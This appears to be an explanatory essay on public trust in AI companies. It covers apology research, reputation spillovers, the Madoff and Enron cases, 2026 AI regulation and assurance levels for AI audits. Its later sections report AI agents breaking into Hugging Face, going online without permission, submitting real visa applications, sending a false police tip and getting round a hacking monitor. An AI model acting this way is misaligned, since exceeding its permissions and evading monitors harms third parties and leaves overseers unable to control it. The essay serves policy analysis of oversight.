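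*The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), a more recent set of 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, includes that missing comparison. People and firms that admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than those that kept quiet. Students trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. Using AI to grade essays is much less serious than losing control of a model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to AI companies. If the order does, a company is best off when its secret is never discovered, worse off when it confesses and worst off when someone else exposes it. The earlier calculation about when a company should confess assumed the same order.

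### When an apology works

A company that admits a failure also has to decide how to explain it. The best-known experiments on this are in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), by Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks. Participants watched a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of understating a client's income on a tax return. Depending on the version, the accusation was that the accountant had either misunderstood the tax rules (a failure of competence) or understated the income on purpose to please an important client (a failure of integrity). The accountant then either apologised or denied the accusation.

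An apology repaired trust better when the accusation was about competence, and a denial repaired it better when the accusation was about integrity. In Kim and colleagues' explanation, people accept that good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so an apology can persuade them that the accountant has learned from one. But people assume that an honest accountant would never cheat, so they see an accountant who admits to cheating even once as dishonest. The apology then does more harm by confirming the charge than good by expressing regret.

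In a second experiment, participants later saw evidence of guilt or innocence. When the evidence pointed to guilt, they trusted an accountant more after an apology than after a denial. In *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), Ferrin and the same colleagues found that refusing to comment did as badly as an apology when the accusation concerned integrity, and as badly as a denial when it concerned competence.

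These participants were judging one stranger in a video, and people may be less forgiving of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Still, the results suggest that a company has a reason to present every failure as a technical one. OpenAI could admit that its monitoring had gaps and expect some credit for it. Its reports said much less about the claim that executives heard warnings and put release dates first, which is closer to a charge about integrity. A company that has cheated also has the strongest reason to deny it, at least until evidence turns up. Volkswagen denied cheating for more than a year, so a denial by itself is weak evidence that a company is innocent.

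### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies risk, argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their home and rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that the plant had set up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. News that the managers had behaved well had far less effect.

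Slovic offered several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, while years of safe operation don't. People who distrust an industry also tend to avoid contact with it, and so miss experiences that might change their minds.

Another, simpler reason is that this reaction is often sensible. Suppose a company is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest company never publishes a false report, and a dishonest one does so one time in ten. If a reader checks one report and it is true, the chance that the company is honest rises from 50% to about 53%. After ten true reports, it is about 74%. The chance rises slowly because dishonest companies also publish mostly true reports. A single false report reduces it to zero, because an honest company would never publish one.

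Later work has narrowed Slovic's claim. For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news on average, but much of the difference came from people who already opposed the technology. People with firm views either way mostly read the news as support for what they believed. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect.

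If the same is true of AI, the 45% of Americans with no trust at all in AI leaders will probably see a good system card as advertising and an incident report as an admission of fault. The people in between are more open to persuasion, but a company that reports ten near misses may look worse to them than a competitor that didn't look for any. The public may therefore punish companies for the reporting that regulators want. NASA's aviation scheme avoids this by removing names from reports.

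### Why people use what they distrust

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them don't trust it or the people who make it. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they used AI for research, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that trust had stayed low over the past year even as use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it rose.

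People can use a system without trusting it, so this is not a contradiction. Suppose a chatbot's answer saves someone 30 minutes when it is right and wastes 10 when it is wrong, and the person can tell which after trying it. Even if the chatbot is right only half the time, each question saves 10 minutes on average, so the person has a good reason to use it despite having no reason to believe its answers before trying them.

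Relying on a system is different, because it means acting on its answers without checking them. For someone who follows a chatbot's advice on the dose of a medicine, a 50% success rate would be disastrous. Many people don't rely on AI this way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes people as fairly comfortable with AI having a role in decisions, as long as it doesn't make the final one.

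People can use a company's AI without consenting to be governed by the company. When Larch, the invented developer, counts refusals as failures and releases its model, it decides how much risk of a man-made virus everyone else will bear. A customer who asks Larch's chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to that. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that a large majority of AI users support slowing AI development.

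High usage of AI products is good evidence that they are useful, but very poor evidence that the public accepts how companies manage the dangers. An economist might argue that behaviour is a better guide to trust than polls, so if a billion people keep using these products, perhaps the companies have earned more trust than the polls suggest. This reasoning holds for risks that fall on the user, such as a wrong answer or a leaked conversation, but not for risks that fall on everyone, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses all its benefits without making a catastrophe any less likely.

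### More trust, or better-placed trust?

In these experiments on confessions and apologies, people's trust changed even though the researchers varied only who spoke first or what was said and kept the underlying conduct the same. Labels may work similarly. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label made them more willing to trust and use AI systems, especially where the stakes were high. The systems were hypothetical, so the label raised trust with no audit behind it.

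A government could therefore use good labels and well-timed apologies to raise the share of people who trust AI companies. O'Neill would object, because she wants people to trust only those who are trustworthy.

Her opponents reasonably reply that distrust also does harm. Suppose companies publish 80 true reports and 20 false ones. A trusting public believes 70% of the true reports and 60% of the false ones. A sceptical public believes 50% of the true ones and only 10% of the false ones, so it is much better at telling them apart. Yet the trusting public makes 36 mistakes, by rejecting 24 true reports and believing 12 false ones, while the sceptical public makes 42, by rejecting 40 true reports and believing 2 false ones. Scepticism can therefore lead to more mistakes when most reports are true. People who stop believing experts may also turn to someone who knows less. In a survey by the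 public relations firm Edelman, people were about twice as likely to trust "someone like me" as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI (Fortune, 2025).

But this count gives equal weight to all mistakes. In this example, the sceptical public does better if believing a false report does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. For a report on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the ratio is surely far higher, so O'Neill's aim is right for such reports. For minor matters, such as whether a chatbot summarises emails well, a little too much trust does little harm.

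The public currently shows little sign of distinguishing between AI companies. The CNBC poll asked young adults whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% didn't trust OpenAI's Sam Altman and 70% didn't trust xAI's Elon Musk. Euronews reports that around 75% didn't trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Yet xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index, while Anthropic got the highest grade and had disclosed its own break-ins two weeks before CNBC published the poll results. Some respondents may not have known who Amodei was, and the index is only one group's opinion. Even so, a campaign that persuaded these people to trust AI executives more would probably benefit xAI as much as Anthropic.

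## What happens once the public stops believing the reports?

If people can't tell AI companies apart, they may punish all of them for what one company did, as has happened in other industries when people stopped believing what companies reported. In other cases, customers withdrew their money, legislators tightened the law, companies told the public less, or hardly anything changed.

### German carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal

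After Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light in 2015, American buyers also thought less of other German cars. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared the other German carmakers with the rest of the market after the scandal and used a model of demand to estimate the damage. On average, buyers valued the other German makers' cars at $2,057 less than they otherwise would have, and this loss of reputation cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. The estimate covers only the effect of reputation. Some people who gave up on Volkswagen presumably bought a BMW instead, which would have offset part of the loss.

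BMW seems to have done little to deserve this, since its car mostly stayed within the limit in the road tests that exposed Volkswagen. Mercedes-Benz is a less clear case, because in 2020 its parent company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on diesel emissions tests. Buyers who suspected every German carmaker were therefore partly right, but they couldn't tell which ones to suspect.

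Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett call a shared reputation of this kind a "reputation commons", after the common pasture that any one farmer can ruin by overgrazing. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites earlier research showing how much one company's recall can hurt its rivals' share prices. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company recalling them.

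A company has too little reason to protect a reputation it shares with its rivals. Suppose a break-in by one developer's AI agents costs that developer $50 million in lost business and costs each of its five rivals $20 million. The industry loses $150 million, but the developer at fault bears only a third of it. That developer would refuse to spend $60 million on a safeguard to prevent the break-in, even though the safeguard would save the six companies a net $90 million.

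Barnett and King studied American chemical companies and found that an accident at one did more harm to the others after the Bhopal disaster, and less after the industry set up Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme. Yet members of that programme cut their pollution no faster than other companies did. A later study found that members were having fewer accidents, and investors may have noticed this. It is also possible that the programme improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct, and an accord among AI companies could do the same.

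### Investors whom Madoff never robbed

Bernard Madoff's clients believed his account statements until his fraud came to light in December 2008. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) studied what other people in his victims' communities then did with their own money. A bankruptcy court had released Madoff's client list, which gave the researchers 10,276 names with addresses. They combined this list with deposits at individual bank branches and with investment advisers' official filings, which record how much money each adviser manages and where its clients live. They then compared places with many victims to places with few.

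Advisers lost an extra 4.9% of the money they managed if their clients lived in areas with one standard deviation more Madoff victims per head. Researchers estimated total withdrawals across all advisers at about $363 billion. A court ordered $17 billion in restitution to Madoff's victims, less than 5% of that, so most of the withdrawn money must have belonged to people he hadn't robbed. Advisers with clients in the affected regions were over 40% more likely to close. Bank deposits rose by about 4% in postal districts with more victims. Four years later, there was no sign that the withdrawn money had come back to advisers.

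Madoff's fraud came to light during a financial crisis, and he had targeted older and wealthier people, who might have moved their money to banks anyway. Gurun and colleagues therefore compared affected advisers and districts with unaffected ones of similar wealth, age and religious make-up, and still found the effect. They found no such effect before the fraud was exposed. The evidence that people withdrew money is strong, but the $363 billion total is an extrapolation and much less certain.

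The rise in bank deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch. Madoff had targeted Jewish investors, and withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in places with large Jewish populations. Gurun and colleagues infer that distrust spread mainly between people who knew each other, and less through the news. Clients withdrew less money from advisers who also helped them with financial planning, apparently because that service builds trust. But Madoff was also good at personal contact, so it is poor evidence of honesty.

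### What Congress changed after the Boeing crashes

Congress tightened the rules for approving aircraft through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks to check designs on the agency's behalf, and the manufacturer's managers may not interfere with that employee's work. A manufacturer must also tell the FAA about any system that, like Boeing's MCAS software, can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. It risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each knowing violation. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These rules would have made it much harder for Boeing to withhold its pilot's ten-second response from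 the FAA.

Under the Act, the manufacturer's own employees still do much of the checking, because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to replace them. The Act also dealt mainly with design, but reporting can also fail in the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel and refitted it without its bolts, and that Boeing could not produce a record of the work.

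### When companies say less

Punishment can make companies less forthcoming. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied companies sued in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 over what they had told investors. After the lawsuits, the companies gave investors less information. This makes sense if shareholders can easily sue over a forecast that turns out wrong but can seldom sue over a company's failure to make one.

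*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), by Joel Houston and colleagues, found that the threat of lawsuits can make companies disclose more. The researchers used legal rulings that changed the risk of a shareholder lawsuit for some American companies but not for others. Companies that faced less risk published fewer earnings forecasts than the rest, and the difference was mainly in forecasts of bad news. Shareholders sue companies for withholding bad news, so a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to announce bad news early.

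The two findings are compatible, because companies seem to disclose less when courts punish them for their statements and more when courts punish them for hiding information.

### Facebook kept its users

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook had known since 2015 and hadn't told those users. Surveys by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that the share of users who thought Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% after the scandal. But the number of people who used Facebook every day rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.47 billion by mid-2018.

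This is weaker evidence than the Madoff study, because growth in some countries could have hidden departures in others. In the United States and Canada, though, the number of daily users stayed at about 185 million. People who left would have lost touch with friends who stayed, so many users had a good reason to keep using the service of a company they no longer believed.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas since July 2026

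Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the clearest consequences for AI companies have been legal and political. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The nonprofit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

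An advocacy group brought the case, which is not a class action, in which victims sue together for compensation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order to prevent a repeat. The suit also claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own August report would help the group argue this, because in it the company disclosed that staff had seen an agent on the internet without permission in late May.

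At about the same time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October (first reported in Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, a source told Axios, and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was pitching its planned share sale, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

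The combination of marketing materials and incident records matters most because it lets investigators compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. No AI law in force in the United States gives officials an explicit right to make that comparison. The FTC's concern is with consumers, so it might find it hard to show deception if a company told the public nothing about a dangerous internal model and customers never used that model.

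### California reopens its law

OpenAI once lobbied against SB 53, California's reporting law, but later became the first major developer to ask the state to strengthen it. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company defined such incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

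That would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the real visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted or the false tip it sent to the police. An agent that got round its developer's own controls without reaching anyone else would not count either. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

An expert interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that the new rules might protect OpenAI's lead, because competitors would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had said its own new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The suspicion is reasonable, but it is a weak argument against the rules, because a company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that it would prevent break-ins. The cost to rivals would depend on which companies the legislature chose to cover.

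On 7 December, the first day of the new state legislative session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that went much further. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would make developers report incidents like the summer's break-ins within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside large developers (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so it would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue.

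The bill would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). That change alone would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, so the wider definition of an incident matters more.

Governor Gavin Newsom has also shifted his position. His administration recently recommended baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for models, both of which were in a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53, welcomed the change.

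### Did people disbelieve the companies, or fear AI?

Much of this might have happened even if everyone had believed every report. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the FTC's investigation to incidents that companies had not previously disclosed, which suggests distrust of the companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) links the subpoenas to public concern about the models themselves. The contents of the demands and bills are better evidence of what regulators and legislators were worried about. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) is the source for several of the bills below.

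| Response | Apparent concern |
|---|---|
| FTC demands for incident records and marketing materials | Whether companies misled customers |
| AB 1: 24-hour incident reports and evaluators assigned by the state | Reliance on what companies choose to disclose |
| AB 1: power to suspend a model's training, use or release | AI that escapes control |
| SB 27: monthly reports on how developers use their computing power, with independent verification | Whether companies' figures are true |
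| SB 27: power to limit the computing power spent on frontier research | AI that improves itself |
| AB 25: limits on using workers' data to train AI that could replace them | Jobs |
| A proposed moratorium on data centres | Data centres |
| The nonprofit's suit against OpenAI | The break-in itself |

The November elections are clearer evidence of fear about AI's effects. Much of the campaigning on AI was about jobs, the effect of data centres on electricity bills, and children's use of chatbots. Even a fully accurate system card might not ease any of these worries.

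People did believe the companies when they reported their own failures. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the sense of danger grew as developers disclosed dozens of incidents in which they had lost control of their models. Bauer-Kahan's office builds its case for AB 1 on such disclosures, and complains that the public knows about many of the incidents only because companies volunteered them. She objects to depending on companies' willingness to talk, but doesn't accuse them of inventing anything.

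People can reasonably believe a company's admissions more readily than its reassurances, since a company seldom gains by making up an embarrassing failure. But this puts an honest developer in an awkward position, because people discount its good news but believe its bad news and ask for tougher laws in response.

### Will punishing disclosure silence the next company?

Some people worry that lawsuits and subpoenas will discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic's case is the best evidence for this. It disclosed three break-ins that probably nobody else would have revealed, and less than three months later the FTC wanted its executives to testify. A developer that never searched its records would have had no incidents to disclose, and might have attracted less attention.

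The events of 2026 don't yet show that companies have stopped disclosing incidents. OpenAI received much hostile coverage after its first announcement on 21 July, but Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. The nonprofit's lawsuit and the FTC's investigation became public at the end of September, but on 9 October Anthropic still published its account of the visa applications and the false police tip.

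This is weak evidence, however. Anthropic had by then told the agencies involved, so the news might have come out anyway, and a company that hid an incident would not appear in the record. The longest known delay between an incident and its disclosure in 2026 was about eight months, so if a developer began hiding incidents in October, outsiders might not notice anything unusual until the following summer.

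The earlier formula for confession helps show when the worry is justified. In its main example, confessing cost $50 million and a discovered cover-up cost $201 million, so the company confessed if it put the chance of exposure above about 25%. If every confession also brings $30 million in legal costs, confessing costs $80 million, and the company confesses only if it puts the chance of exposure above about 40%. But if courts and regulators add $130 million to the cost of a discovered cover-up, the threshold falls back to about 24%.

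Punishing companies that disclose their failures discourages disclosure unless companies that hide them can expect considerably worse punishment. At present, that isn't certain. State officials say SB 53 didn't require a report about the Hugging Face event, so a company that stayed silent about a similar one might have broken no reporting rule. AB 1 would make that silence an offence. Leniency for companies that report promptly would further increase the difference in punishment, but Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill doesn't mention any.

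Full immunity in return for honest reporting would go too far. Hugging Face did nothing wrong, and it should not lose its right to compensation because the company whose agents attacked it later gave a frank account. A state can reduce the fines it imposes to reward honesty and still let victims claim compensation.

### What decides how people react?

People seem to act on distrust when they know someone who was harmed. Madoff's fraud was national news, but it affected bank deposits only locally. Congress acted on aircraft certification after 346 people died and their families campaigned for a new law. The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody and had few victims whom an ordinary person might know. The main victim was a technology company.

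To leave a company they distrust, people also need an alternative they trust. Madoff's neighbours could move their money to a bank, where the federal government insured most deposits, and Volkswagen's customers could buy a Japanese car. Someone who distrusts OpenAI can switch to a rival's chatbot but may well distrust the rival too, and no AI product has anything like deposit insurance. Most people will therefore probably keep using AI while distrusting the companies that make it, as Facebook's users did with Facebook.

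Legislators can act even if customers don't. California's Democratic leaders have strong reasons to pass something like AB 1, since the state's attorney general sponsors it and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both AB 1 and SB 27, thinks a bill as aggressive as SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier (*RTFB*). But Governor Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills.

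Congress could also overrule California. According to Newsweek, a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it as written, the effect on reporting would depend on whether its own rules were as strict as those California wants.

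## Would independent auditors be more trustworthy?

The draft Great American AI Act would require audits of the leading AI developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The idea comes from finance, where investors rely on accountants to inspect company books that they can't inspect themselves. Whether it would work for AI depends on what the auditors could see and whether a company could replace an auditor who reported unwelcome findings.

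The most detailed plan for independent audits is a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. Brundage founded an institute that promotes AI audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that test models, so they aren't neutral. But they are frank about how little an auditor could establish today.

### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues would welcome companies responding to distrust by publishing more, but they think some of the most important facts, such as how a developer's filters work, should stay secret. They expect companies to withhold more over time, as criminals learn from what is published. Many of the facts companies do publish mean little to non-specialists.

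Company staff who are rushing to meet a release date may narrow a test or approve it too early, and close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. Independent auditors have less reason to do either. Those who work with several companies can also notice when one lacks a safeguard that the others consider basic.

### What the auditors would see

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about everything else. An auditor might test a well-guarded public chatbot while a large customer uses a version with weaker safeguards. The developer might relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation might still do harm when it has tools and runs for hours. A company with a secure website might still protect its model weights badly.

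Auditors would need versions of the model without safeguards, incident reports, notes of meetings and records of who approved each release. They would also interview staff and check the company's records of how it used its computing power, since an undisclosed training run would leave a gap in them. To protect trade secrets, they could work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors. If a company withheld something without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

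### One claim at four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, claims that its safeguard, a filter for questions about dangerous viruses, was on for every customer on release day.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor has a few weeks and mostly remote access. Larch lets the auditor turn the filter on and off, and states in writing that it was on at launch. The auditor sends hundreds of dangerous requests, and the filter blocks nearly all of them. The auditor can conclude that the filter works and that nothing in Larch's documents contradicts the claim, but has only Larch's word that the filter was on at launch.

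At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence. They compare statistical patterns in the models' answers to confirm that customers are using the model Larch supplied for testing, read a sample of logs and the release checklist, and interview the engineers. The auditor can then conclude that the filter was on for that release. An auditor who also repeated Larch's virology test would see the 30 refusals that Larch's system card left out. But the auditor could still miss a skilful forgery or an unfiltered version that Larch supplied to one customer.

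At AAL-3, or high assurance, the auditor stays for years, may examine any system and monitors the filter automatically. The auditor can conclude that the filter was on in every version that customers could use. The certificate lapses if Larch changes the filter. To deceive this auditor, Larch would have to tamper with the monitoring.

At AAL-4, or very high assurance, the auditors assume that Larch is trying to cheat. Several independent teams check tamper-evident logs, test the hardware and arrive without notice. They can determine whether the filter was on even if Larch worked hard to fake the evidence. Brundage and colleagues have in mind the standard of proof countries need for an arms-control treaty.

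| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with better protection for secrets and agreed methods |
| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

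On these estimates, AAL-1 is feasible in December 2026, AAL-2 may be, and the two higher levels are not. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at either level can catch carelessness, but they can't reliably catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditor. Someone who thinks AI executives are lying therefore has little reason to be reassured by any audit available today.

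The assurance levels also measure how sure the auditor is, rather than how safe the company is. An auditor could give very high assurance that a filter was on even if the filter was useless. OpenAI's monitor for hacking requests was running when British testers found a way round it in about ten hours.

### Why Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million. It had kept debts out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships it treated as separate businesses. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

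Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had excellent access, with permanent offices in Enron's building. But Enron paid the firm $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. When one of Andersen's own accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. As federal investigators began asking questions, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

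The risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from signing off on Enron's accounts. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which supports AI audits, cites that collapse to show how much auditors have at stake when they sign. But the partners who ran the Enron account would have lost the most if Enron had left, while the whole firm shared the risk of a scandal.

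Brundage and colleagues attribute failures like Andersen's audits of Enron to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. A common safeguard applies when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees, but it would not have helped in this case because Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen's Houston office was the part of the firm that depended on Enron, so a rule for AI auditors should also cover the pay and careers of the people who lead each audit.

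### What Congress changed after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors, and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. It also ended the accounting profession's self-regulation by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which could decide who may audit public companies, inspect their work and fine them.

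Inspecting auditors seems to have improved their work. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments let the board's inspectors in and others refused. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Still, in 46% of the audits the board inspected in 2023, its staff thought the auditor had signed off without enough evidence. The inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

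Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they ran one as an experiment.

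### Factories that could not choose their auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Auditors needed a certificate, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800, while factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

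The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new scheme that ran through 2009 and 2010. The other factories kept the old system. The scheme made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly
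- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000

The engineers also checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. For dust and soot, the auditors reported that 93% of those factories met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

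| Measure | Old system | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, for all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust and soot readings that auditors put just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings that the engineers put in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution when the scheme assigned them than when a factory hired them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

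About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty factories under the old system also raise the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers reduce their influence.

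The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the scheme got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, so the bonuses probably had some effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could secretly top up an auditor's fixed fee if nobody repeated the readings. Repeated readings would also be a weak deterrent if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

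### Who should choose and pay an AI company's auditor?

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the Joint Commitment have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They face no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). As reported, the Joint Commitment includes none of the four changes the researchers made in Gujarat. Illinois will also let developers choose and pay their auditors.

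Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and calls the accord's weakness a "giant loophole". Desai's firm sells audits and would probably benefit from a system of accreditation, but the question is a good one. In Gujarat, engineers checked the auditors by repeating the readings.

Changing who pays the auditor could well matter less for Google and OpenAI than for small textile factories. The AI companies attract far more scrutiny, and many of the best-known AI testers are nonprofits that care about safety and would lose their credibility if caught flattering a client. But fame did not prevent Andersen's audits of Enron from failing, and an auditor can feel pressure without doing anything dishonest. Brundage and colleagues point out that a tester who needs a developer's permission to see its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

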